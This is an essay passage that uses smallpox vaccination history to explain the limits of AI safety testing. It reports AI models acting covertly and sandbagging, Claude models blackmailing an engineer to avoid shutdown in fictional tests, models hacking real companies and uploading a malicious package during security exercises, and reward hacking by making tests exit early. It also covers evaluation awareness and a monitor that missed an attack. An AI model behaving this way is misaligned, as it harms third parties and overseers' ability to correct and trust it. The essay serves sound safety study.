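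Vaccinating people deliberately made it possible to test whether the procedure protected them from smallpox. On 14 May 1796 Jenner vaccinated James Phipps, a healthy boy of about eight. On 1 July he inoculated him with smallpox through several punctures and cuts in both arms, and Phipps did not get the disease. Jenner tried again several months later with the same result.

One boy was not enough to convince other doctors, and the Royal Society turned down a paper from Jenner in 1797. Phipps might have resisted smallpox because he had already had an unnoticed case, or because the smallpox matter used to test him was too weak, as Maitland suspected at Newgate. Jenner knew this second danger well. He describes a doctor who carried smallpox matter in a corked vial in a warm pocket until it rotted. It inflamed his patients' arms but did not give them smallpox, and many, believing they were safe,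 later died of the disease.

In 1798 Jenner vaccinated a series of children and had three of them, William Summers, William Pead and a boy named Barge, inoculated with smallpox matter. None caught smallpox. Jenner's nephew Henry, who inoculated Pead and Barge, used some of the same matter on a patient who had never had cowpox, and that patient developed smallpox in the usual way. This showed that the matter was active, so Pead and Barge really were resistant. Scientists now call such a check a positive control. The equivalent in AI is to run the same attack on a copy of the model without the safety technique. If the attack fails on that copy too, it was too weak to test the technique.

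Including Phipps, four vaccinated children had been given a challenge test, and all four had passed. In Scheuchzer's figures, only 39 of 897 variolated people, about 4%, showed no effect, and some of those were probably immune already. If vaccination had done nothing and the cases were independent, the chance of all four children resisting would have been about four in a million. The tests were therefore good evidence that vaccination protected at least some children. They were very poor evidence about how often it would fail, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, calculated by the method used for Nettleton's patients, is 53%.

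Jenner did not test all the children he had vaccinated that spring. After so many failed attempts to give smallpox to people who had had cowpox, he thought it unnecessary. Larger trials soon followed, including William Woodville's at a London smallpox hospital, but they could not show how long the protection lasted either.

### Failures too rare to count

Nettleton needed only 61 patients because he was comparing variolation with a disease that killed almost one person in five. To rule out a rarer failure, a tester needs many more trials. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the failure rate, as long as no failure occurs. To show that variolation killed fewer than one patient in 500, Watson would have needed about 1,500 patients without a death. For a failure rate of one in a million, the calculation is:

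*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3,000,000

This gives three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it handles all of them safely. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. If users make a million such requests a day, this result is compatible with up to 300 failures a day. That may be tolerable if each failure is a rude answer, but not if one of them could help someone kill thousands of people.

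A developer can run three million tests more easily than Nettleton could have found three million patients. A program can generate the prompts and another model can grade the answers. But the calculation requires independent trials, and a million rewordings of the same thousand requests are not independent. If the model has a weakness that none of the thousand requests exposes, the rewordings will all miss it too. Long tasks also take much longer to test than single answers. Three million one-hour tasks would take one copy of a model more than 300 years, although many copies could run at the same time.

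The test conditions also have to resemble actual use. A developer chooses the test prompts, but once the model is public, some users will search for inputs that make it fail, and they need to find only one. The failure rate on the test prompts is a poor guide to how long a determined search will take.

Developers can try to get around these numbers as Watson did, by measuring something more common than the disaster itself. They might count small deceptions to estimate the risk of a large one. Watson could rely on a century of experience with smallpox patients that linked the number of pocks to the risk of death. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, because no model has yet caused the worst failures that people fear. A model that rarely tells small lies may also be less likely to deceive people when much more is at stake, but a developer who assumes this is relying on a theory.

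Developers can learn a great deal about common failures from testing alone. A few hundred trials will show whether a technique has reduced harmful answers from 20% to 2%. But if a failure must not happen even once in a million uses, developers usually can't run enough tests to remove most of the uncertainty. To justify more confidence, they need another reason, such as an understanding of why the failure cannot occur or a barrier that would contain it.

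### When a model recognises the test

The smallpox trials had one advantage that AI tests lack. Being in a trial could change how patients behaved and how well their doctors looked after them, but it could not change the virus. Matter active enough to infect Henry Jenner's unprotected patient would have infected a susceptible person in any other house in Gloucestershire.

A language model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Researchers call recognizing these signs "evaluation awareness". Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or a secret document conveniently left open near a tempting opportunity. The model's training data also includes a lot of text about AI testing. This can matter even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, because it may have learned that behaving well is the right response to this kind of prompt.

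Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time when it does not. If it recognises 95% of the tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 0.5%, and users will experience a rate closer to 10%. More tests of the same kind will make the developer's estimate more precise, but will not bring it closer to the rate users experience.

Comparing two copies of the model does not solve this either, because the safety technique may make the treated copy better at recognising when it is being tested. Massey worried that the two groups of patients differed from the start. The two copies of the model start out the same, but the intervention may create a difference that affects the measurement.

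### Training a model not to act covertly

In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They treated these as a measurable substitute for scheming, in which an AI hides that it is pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

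The researchers tested deliberative alignment, which teaches a model a set of written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. The principles here prohibited deceiving people and acting covertly. They then measured the model's behaviour in 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training examples and covered more than 180 scenarios.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
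|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is a fall of about 97% for both models, proportionally larger than the difference in mortality between natural smallpox and variolation in Jurin's tables. The technique also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that researchers had trained into it, but further attempts to provoke that model still uncovered misbehaviour.

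The models wrote out their reasoning before acting. This reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and did so more often after the training. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers altered the reasoning to put either more or less emphasis on the situation being a test, then let the model continue. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more common when it did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement.

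Better recognition of tests probably does not explain the whole fall in o3's covert action. Suppose the training only made o3 recognise tests more often, and o3 never acted covertly when it recognised one. It would still have acted covertly in at least 13% of the cases where it suspected nothing, so it would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests to bring the overall rate down to 0.4%. That is a lot to assume, but it can't be ruled out, because a model could recognise a test without writing this down. The true rate of covert action in ordinary use could therefore be well above 0.4%, even if the technique is useful.

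The study was more informative than a comparison of scores because the researchers suspected how the result might be misleading and changed that one thing to check. Jenner's nephew had done something similar when he checked that his smallpox matter was active. Neither check required a full explanation of the intervention, but testers do have to suspect what else could produce a good result, and they may not think of every possibility.

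### The problem in late 2026

The 2025 study relied on reading the models' written reasoning, and its researchers warned that this would work less well if models stopped reasoning in ordinary English. By late 2026, evaluators were reporting that frontier models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning. When asked, newer models could also better control what their reasoning revealed. Testers therefore have less reason than before to conclude that a model did not notice a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

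Evaluators can build tests from records of real use, which contain fewer artificial clues that the model is being tested. They can also watch for misbehaviour after release, much as Jurin followed up reports that variolated patients had caught smallpox again. Some use a model's internals to check whether its good behaviour depends on recognising the test. Monitoring after release gives the most realistic evidence, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

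Models can also mistake reality for a test. In several cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, testers told models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models broke into real companies' systems and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Their belief that nothing was real made their behaviour more harmful. Developers therefore cannot correct a test score by assuming that a model always looks safer than it is when it believes it is being tested. They have to find out what the model believed about its situation and how that belief changed its behaviour.

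## Does a tested result hold when conditions change?

Jenner gave James Phipps both of his challenge tests within months of vaccinating him. They showed that the boy was immune at the time, but not how long his immunity would last. Jenner nevertheless claimed that vaccination protected people for life. He had some reason to think so, because he had cases of people who resisted smallpox decades after catching cowpox. But people who worked with cows may have renewed their immunity by catching cowpox more than once. *Edward Jenner's Inquiry; a bicentenary analysis* (1999) calls the experimental evidence for his claims slender.

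### How doctors found that protection fades

In the 1820s, German doctors saw smallpox in people who had been successfully vaccinated as children, although usually in a much milder form, according to Hüntelmann (2020), in *Smallpox vaccination in the German Empire*. Doctors could explain this in several ways, and each explanation called for a different remedy. If the first vaccination had not taken properly, vaccinators needed to be more careful. If the lymph had weakened as vaccinators passed it from arm to arm for a quarter of a century, they needed fresh lymph from cows. If even a good vaccination wore off, people needed a second one.

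In 1829 the government of the kingdom of Württemberg acted on the first explanation and accepted revaccination for people whose scars suggested a poor first vaccination. But people with good scars caught smallpox too, so officials began to revaccinate soldiers and everyone in and around infected houses, whatever their scars looked like. The army surgeon Franz Heim collected the results, and an unsigned 1839 review of his work, *Historical and Critical View of the Small-Pox Epidemics, &c*, reports how people reacted to the new dose of vaccine.

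| Group | Full reaction | Partial reaction | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers with good vaccination scars | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Soldiers with imperfect scars | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| Soldiers with no scar | 34% | 19% | 47% |
| People who had survived smallpox | 32% | 26% | 42% |

The scars made hardly any difference. Heim took a full reaction as a sign that a person could catch smallpox again, but the reviewer noted that the smallpox survivors reacted about as often as the soldiers. Most estimates put second attacks at fewer than one in 250, so judging the danger by reactions to the vaccine greatly overstated it.

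The reactions still helped to distinguish between the other two explanations, weakening lymph and fading protection. Revaccination seldom took within five or six years of the first vaccination, and took more often as the gap grew. If weakening lymph had been the main problem, older people should have been better protected, because their lymph had passed through fewer arms. The reviewer accepted that the pattern pointed to fading protection, but admitted that "we know not what is the nature of the salutary change" that vaccine produces in the body.

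Doctors had to count smallpox cases to find out whether a second vaccination helped. Heim reported that of more than 44,000 people revaccinated in Württemberg in five years, only one, a soldier, later caught the disease. A reviewer was not satisfied, because the army isolated its men during outbreaks and few of those revaccinated had been followed for long.

Prussia, which made revaccination compulsory for its army in 1834, had better figures. *The Foreign Journals*, an 1839 digest of medical news, reports 619 cases of smallpox and similar illnesses in the army in 1834, with 38 deaths. In 1837 there were 94 cases and 3 deaths, although smallpox seemed to be increasing among civilians. Most of the 94 were recruits who fell ill before the army could vaccinate them. Twenty-one had been revaccinated, and none of those had genuine smallpox, but a later instalment records two genuine cases among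 revaccinated soldiers in 1838.

Most members of the French Academy of Medicine opposed revaccination. One critic, Rochoux, used figures from an 1823 epidemic in Marseille, where about 2,000 of 30,000 vaccinated people fell ill, compared with 20 of 2,000 people who had already had smallpox. The vaccinated were nearly seven times as likely to catch the disease. But only 20 of them died, compared with 4 in the other group, so their overall risk of death was a third as high. Rochoux thought this protection was good enough. He feared that revaccination would destroy public confidence in vaccination and prevent doctors from telling how well the first dose worked. A second intervention does make the first harder to measure, but that is a poor reason to leave people with fading protection.

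### The disputed figures of 1870–71

The most famous figures in favour of revaccination come from the Franco-Prussian War, but they are also some of the least reliable. *The Geographical Transmission of Smallpox in the Franco-Prussian War* (Smallman-Raynor and Cliff, 2002) reports 25,077 smallpox deaths among about 1.5 million French soldiers and 297 among a similar number of Germans. Hüntelmann gives more than 23,400 French deaths and 278 German deaths.

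Probably no one counted the French deaths. Leverson, in *Vaccination in the Light of the Royal British Commission* (1897), printed an 1883 letter in which the French War Ministry said it had no figures because it had been unable to collect medical statistics during the war. Leverson fiercely opposed vaccination, but the letter still casts doubt on the usual total. Some writers also gave a number close to that total, 23,469, as the number of French soldiers who fell ill, not the number who died. In 1924 a British MP said that the French government had estimated no more than 6,000 deaths. Hansard (1924) records that Clement Attlee, then a junior war minister, knew of no such statement and named the books from which the higher figure came.

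The German total may be too low. In an 1885 report, the Medical Officer of Health for Hackney counted 297 deaths in the field army alone and another 162 among troops at home. If 6,000 French soldiers and 459 German soldiers died, there were still about thirteen French deaths for every German one. The report also uses German records to compare French prisoners held in Germany with German troops stationed at home. Smallpox killed 1,963 of 372,918 prisoners and 162 of 300,424 German troops, so the prisoners' death rate was roughly ten times as high.

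Revaccination does not explain all of the difference between the two armies. The prisoners were exhausted and crowded together, and the armies differed in other ways too. France had vaccinated new recruits since 1859, but many of those vaccinations failed, and men who enlisted during the war were often not vaccinated. The figures are good evidence that the German army was much better protected, but they don't show how much protection the second dose added.

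In 1874, before Robert Koch published his work on anthrax, the first of his studies linking a microbe to a disease, the new German Empire made vaccination compulsory for infants and revaccination compulsory at about the age of twelve. Doctors and officials had learned by counting cases, without germ theory, that protection faded and that revaccination restored it. Vaccinated people were catching smallpox within ten years of Jenner's *Inquiry*, but the first German armies adopted revaccination only after about thirty years, and a law for all German civilians came after 76. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because tracking protection over twenty years takes twenty years. The rest came from arguments over the cause and from governments that waited for an epidemic before they acted.

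### Borrowing the method for other diseases

Vaccination also encouraged doctors to try protecting people against other diseases in the same way. Around 1850 the Paris physician Joseph-Alexandre Auzias-Turenne inoculated apes with matter from syphilitic sores in an attempt to show that syphilis could infect animals. *Bibliographical Notices* (1853) reports that he noticed each new sore was smaller than the one before. He concluded that repeated inoculation could make the body resistant, and proposed using it on people. Supporters of this "syphilisation" promoted it as both a cure and a protection that would work like vaccination.

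Wilhelm Boeck, a professor in Christiania (now Oslo), began trials of syphilisation in 1852 and later treated children. His *History, Theory and Practice of Syphilisation* (1865) defined the method as inoculating a patient repeatedly with matter from early sores until the body no longer responded. Boeck was convinced that it worked, but the early symptoms of syphilis often disappear without treatment, so a doctor who inoculated patients for months would see many of them improve whether or not the inoculations helped.

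The shrinking sores were misleading too. Doctors then used the word "chancre" for both the hard sore of early syphilis and the soft sore of an unrelated infection, now called chancroid. They could give the same person chancroid again and again. Much of the matter used in syphilisation probably came from soft sores. If so, patients who stopped reacting to it had gained no protection from syphilis.

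Testing syphilis inoculation with a challenge like Jenner's would have exposed healthy people to a disease nobody could cure. *Syphilization*, an 1857 notice, mentions the "melancholy results" of some attempts to verify the method. The Paris Academy of Medicine rejected it with only two members in favour, according to *Inoculation for Syphilis* (1853). At a later congress, the venereal disease specialist Philippe Ricord challenged Auzias-Turenne to try it on himself. *International Medical Congress* reports that Auzias-Turenne offered his records instead.

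British cattle owners made a similar assumption in 1866. Cattle plague, or rinderpest, had reached London the previous summer and was spreading across the country. The physician Charles Murchison thought it closely resembled smallpox, because it was very contagious and caused a skin eruption. If it was a kind of smallpox, vaccination ought to prevent it. Many owners vaccinated their herds early in the year, but the vaccinated animals caught the plague and died like the others. In February Parliament made the slaughter of infected cattle compulsory, which, together with limits on moving animals, brought the outbreak under control.

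Both attempts relied on similarities that people could see. Vaccination works because the cowpox and smallpox viruses are close relatives, which nobody could have known at the time. The rinderpest virus is instead related to the measles virus. Knowing this would have spared owners the trouble of vaccinating their cattle, but they still learned of their mistake within months because the plague was widespread and killed quickly. Syphilis develops over years, and Boeck was still defending his method in 1865. Ignorance of the mechanism did the most lasting harm where results were slow and hard to interpret. Jenner's success was not extended to other diseases until Louis Pasteur began making vaccines for them around 1880.

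### The Navy's limes

An intervention can also stop working because someone changes it without realising that the change matters. Scurvy, which causes bleeding gums and eventually death, comes from a lack of vitamin C. In 1795 the Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews, and the disease became rare in the fleet. Nobody knew which part of the juice prevented scurvy, and many doctors credited the acid.

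In the 1860s the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as effective as lemon juice at preventing scurvy, and preparation and storage weakened it further. The switch seemed harmless because limes are just as acidic and people often called both juices "lime juice". The difference hardly showed for years because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors seldom went long without fresh food.

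A naval expedition to the Arctic in 1875–76 had a serious outbreak of scurvy, although it carried plenty of lime juice. An official inquiry reasonably criticised the leaders for sending out sledge parties without the juice, but did not question its quality. Some doctors began to doubt that citrus juice prevented scurvy at all, and blamed tainted meat.

Around 1918, researchers at the Lister Institute in London fed measured amounts of lemon and lime juice to guinea pigs and monkeys. They found that lime juice was weaker, and they did so more than a decade before chemists identified vitamin C. So the Navy did not strictly need to know the active component, but it did need to test the new juice as carefully as a new treatment. It had no reason to do so while it believed it was still using the old one.

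AI developers are in a similar position when they reuse a safety technique on a new model. They may have changed the model's size, its training data and the tasks it is rewarded for, without knowing which of these the technique depends on.

### Which safety training carries over

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations. It had worked well enough for chatbots, but it did not prepare models to act as agents, which use tools and pursue a goal by themselves.

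The researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 to find training that would carry over to new situations. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in situations that tempted it to do so. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples. The table gives amounts in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

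| Additional training | Amount | Bad actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the assistant resists temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same method with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

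The second and third rows are the most informative comparison. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but the set in which it explained its values more fully reduced bad actions much more. In the advice examples, the assistant was not tempted itself and only had to give a thoughtful answer to a user who had a dilemma. This training still matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad actions rose to 19%.

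The study also shows that a good test score can mislead. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had been given the newer kinds of training. Training a model on situations close to the test can therefore stop the test from revealing a problem that mostly remains. The model trained on advice did better than the others on a broader assessment, which is stronger evidence that its improvement was general.

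Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the benefit faded, as the protection from vaccination did. They trained some models on documents about Anthropic's principles, then put them through reinforcement learning, and the improvement lasted. But they chose tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result does not show that the benefit would survive long training that rewards a model for finishing tasks by any means available.

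The training gives the model reasons for good behaviour, but its developers do not fully know why the training works. Kutasov and colleagues say that this limits how well they can predict the model's behaviour in new settings. They used the techniques on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but had no systematic evidence about how the effect changes as models become more capable.

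### Security tests that reached the real internet

Some of those later models took part in the 2026 security tests in which models broke into real companies' systems after being told they had no internet access. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents covering seven test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

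Claude Mythos 5 did the most serious damage. It created an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model then used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite clear signs that it was on the real internet.

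An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real. Most of the evidence it found suggested that the internet was real, but the model concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

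Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, largely because the models said they were in a simulation. The September assessment revised this view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and edited what it saw to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model became more willing to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw single pieces of evidence without the rest of the run, they were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and that all the models had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise.

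These incidents show that good behaviour in dilemmas about blackmail and sabotage did not guarantee restraint during a long technical task. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed this problem. They had never included a security exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted systems. The incidents do not show that the training in *Teaching Claude Why* was useless. Nobody knows what the same models would have done without it, and Kutasov and colleagues had warned that it would not stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards.

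Anthropic has since built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in about 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always wrote that the situation was simulated, and this time they were right. The lower rate may mean the newer models are more careful, but it can't show what they would do with a real target.

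A more capable model may also find actions that no developer has thought to test, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that results from weaker systems will carry over. Monitoring after release can catch some of these actions, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably blocked the behaviour seen in the incidents. But another monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it, like the model, accepted the argument that nothing was real.

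## Can hidden harms be found without knowing the cause?

Doctors could detect fading protection because it led to smallpox cases, which they were already counting. An intervention can also do harm that the usual test does not measure, so it may keep passing that test for years. Vaccination did such harm by spreading syphilis, and probably also by spreading smallpox in its first large trial.

### Smallpox in the cowpox vaccine

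William Woodville, physician to the London Smallpox and Inoculation Hospital, published the results of that trial in 1799 as *Reports of a series of inoculations for the variolae vaccinae, or cow-pox*. According to a synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's, the book describes 200 patients, most of them children, and includes a table of who infected whom. Woodville later variolated most of the patients to test whether they were immune.

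Many of Woodville's patients broke out in pustules like those of smallpox, and he thought cowpox could cause them. Jenner disagreed. He had taken matter from different cows in three successive years and had never seen such an eruption, so he supposed that smallpox matter had entered Woodville's patients along with the vaccine. Jenner was probably right, because Woodville was vaccinating people in a hospital that treated smallpox.

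Woodville's challenge tests could not have revealed the contamination. Someone who had caught smallpox from contaminated lymph would be immune and would pass the test just as someone protected by cowpox would. Jenner found the problem by comparing side effects in two places. He also needed the idea that matter from one disease could travel with matter from another, but he did not need to know what either contained.

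### "Spurious" cowpox

Jenner's explanation of Woodville's results also cleared cowpox of blame, and he had another that did the same for almost any failure. *Evidence-Based Medicine in the Eighteenth Century* (Beale and Beale, 2005) prints the letters in which he developed it. In October 1798 Jan Ingen Housz, a Dutch physician who had variolated the Austrian imperial family, wrote to Jenner about a Wiltshire farmer named Henry Stiles. Stiles had caught severe cowpox about thirty years earlier. When a surgeon variolated him after he recovered, he developed smallpox and gave it to his father, who died. Beale and Beale found that the father's burial in February 1769 fits the story.

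Jenner answered that he had no doubt that "perfect" cowpox protected people for life, but that cowpox matter in an "imperfect" state did not. He also distinguished true cowpox from "spurious" cowpox. These distinctions had some basis, since cows get other sores on their udders and lymph can spoil. But the *Inquiry* had distinguished true from spurious cowpox only in a footnote. Jenner also changed his explanation of why Elizabeth Sarsenet, a dairymaid, caught smallpox after cowpox. He had blamed the mildness of her cowpox, but now he suspected the matter that had infected her.

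He suggested that, until doctors knew more, they check each vaccination by variolating the patient afterwards. This would have revealed bad lymph within weeks, but it would also have given smallpox to the people whose vaccination had failed.

### Syphilis from arm-to-arm vaccination

Each child who supplied lymph could also pass on other infections. *Vaccination-induced syphilis and the Hübner malpractice litigation* (2012) describes a Bavarian doctor whom prosecutors accused of vaccinating 13 infants from a child with syphilis. The case was in court from April 1853 to May 1854. According to *Communication of Syphilis by Vaccine Lymph*, an 1856 notice, the imprisonment of a Bavarian vaccinator led Philippe Ricord and other prominent doctors to deny that lymph could carry syphilis.

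They seemed to have strong evidence. In 1856 the British health official John Simon asked leading doctors in three countries whether they had any reason to suspect it, and almost all of the nearly 600 who replied said no. *Vaccinal Syphilis*, part of a report to the Ohio State Medical Society, names eight vaccinators who together had done about 435,000 vaccinations and never seen a case. The rule of three, used earlier for rare failures, would put the risk below about one in 145,000.

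The calculation wrongly assumes that the vaccinations were independent and that the vaccinators would have noticed a case. Most donors were healthy, but one infected donor could infect dozens of children. Syphilis takes about three weeks to appear, by which time a vaccinator had usually stopped checking the arm.

In 1861 an outbreak at Rivalta in Italy made the harm much harder to deny. Of 63 children vaccinated with lymph from one source, 44 developed syphilis (46 by another count), and some of their nurses caught it. Two years later, in *Vaccinal Syphilis*, the Paris surgeon Chassaignac traced a case of syphilis to vaccination in a two-year-old who had come to his hospital seven weeks after being vaccinated. Neither parent had the disease, so the child was unlikely to have inherited it. Some doctors remained unconvinced. *Animal Vaccination and Vaccinal Syphilis* quotes a French writer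 who insisted in 1870 that there was no case of vaccinal syphilis "properly so called", much as Jenner had dismissed awkward cases of cowpox.

The remedy was to grow lymph on calves, which doctors believed could not catch syphilis. A Naples physician had developed the method early in the century, and it spread after a medical congress at Lyon in 1864. Belgium adopted it in 1865, American producers in 1870 and Germany by 1884. But vaccinators in Naples itself mostly used lymph from abandoned children until 1893, according to *The XIX century smallpox prevention in Naples* (Buonaguro, Tornesello and Buonaguro, 2015).

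Doctors did all this before 1905, when researchers identified the bacterium that causes syphilis. But they knew syphilis was contagious and kept records of who had supplied lymph to whom. Their belief about calves was less well supported. As late as 1900, in *An Experiment in the Transmission of Syphilis to Calves*, Ravenel complained that most textbooks stated it without describing the experiments behind it, and he tested it himself.

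Calf lymph also removed a danger that few people had recognised. In 1883, 191 of 1,289 shipyard workers in Bremen developed jaundice after vaccination with human lymph. They had hepatitis B, whose virus remained unknown until the 1960s.

### Asking for the behaviour in order to prevent it

Inoculation prompting is the closest counterpart in AI. The first papers on the technique appeared in October 2025. Anthropic reported good results with it that November, and other researchers found side effects over the following year.

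The technique is for training that teaches a model something useful and something harmful at once. A common example of the harmful part is reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For instance, a model might write a program that exits before the tests run, so that no test can fail. Models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes also behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code later praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

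A developer inoculates a model by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and leaving the answers unchanged. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used coding problems whose answers cheated by hard-coding the result of the one visible test. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", trained the model on the altered examples, and then gave it new problems without the instruction. The model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts.

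They tried the technique in three other settings: misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and hostile replies on Reddit. With a suitable prompt, the model learned less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skill, but such a prompt could be hard to find. In the mathematics setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

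In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. A model normally learns both habits from such data. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. The team then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when training on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, but the broader misbehaviour almost disappeared.

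MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the technique to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their models learned to hack coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, then began to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their developers' aims. When the team added a prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models kept hacking, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026).

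### Why the prompt might work

Tan and colleagues proposed that the prompt reduces the pressure on a model to learn the bad behaviour in general. During training, the procedure raises the score of each correct token in proportion to how little the model expected it:

push on the correct token's score = 1 − probability the model already gave it

Suppose a model would give a Spanish word a probability of 1% after an ordinary question, but 90% after an instruction to speak Spanish. Training's push toward that word is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it, so training with the instruction does much less to make the model always speak Spanish. The model still gives the capital letters a low probability, so it learns to use them.

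Several experiments support this account. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but did not mention flaws in the code, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. They also trained a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". These prompts worked as inoculations only after the model had learned what each name implied. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that produced a behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases.

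A fifth case did not fit. None of the prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 base model cheat on coding problems, so they should have done little to make cheating less surprising, yet inoculation still worked on that model. Either the prompts changed the model's predictions in a way the test missed, or something else helped.

Not all the researchers had expected this explanation. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, the post announcing the work by Wichers and colleagues, a team member recalled first thinking that a model told to cheat would be following instructions when it cheated, so training would not teach it to disobey. The team member later came to think that the prompt works by making the model behave even worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen its tendency to hack. Wichers and colleagues thus had a useful technique before they agreed on why it worked.

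### A habit tied to its prompt

Another possibility was that the model still learns the bad behaviour, but shows it only when a certain sentence from the training prompt is present. The developer removes that sentence before testing, so the model would seem not to have learned the behaviour. If this explanation were right, any fixed text could serve as the cue, even if it didn't mention the behaviour.

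In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (February 2026), Riché and Warncke checked this by repeating seven experimental setups from the October papers with extra comparisons. In some runs they replaced the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant statement, such as the fact that Venus spins clockwise. In others they used thousands of rewordings of the prompt, so the model had no single sentence to use as a cue.

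| Training data | Did irrelevant prompts suppress learned behaviour? | Did inoculation also weaken the wanted behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of writing styles | Strongly | Strongly |
| Spanish in capital letters | No | Strongly |
| Bad medical advice | Moderately | Strongly |
| Insecure code | Moderately | Strongly |
| Reward hacking in harmless tasks | Moderately | Strongly |
| Coding problems with cheating answers | Unclear | Unclear |
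| Hostile but persuasive replies | Moderately | Moderately |

Irrelevant prompts had some effect in five of the seven setups. Rewording the inoculation prompt often restored the wanted behaviour, but it usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. Riché and Warncke concluded that tying behaviour to the prompt accounts for part of the benefit seen in earlier studies, though they could not tell how much. They still thought that when the technique works well, most of its effect comes from genuine inoculation.

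These results are rougher than they may look in the table. Each point came from a single training run, on weaker models than GPT-4.1. Wichers and colleagues had also tried unrelated prompts in October, which worked much worse than real inoculation prompts. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, an ICML 2026 study, also found an effect beyond that of placebo prompts. In three models with 6.9 billion weights, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

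### Prompts that bring the misbehaviour back

If training has tied a model's bad behaviour to a prompt, someone may trigger the behaviour by accident. To test for this, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, April 2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They then asked the copies general questions under various system prompts, which are standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

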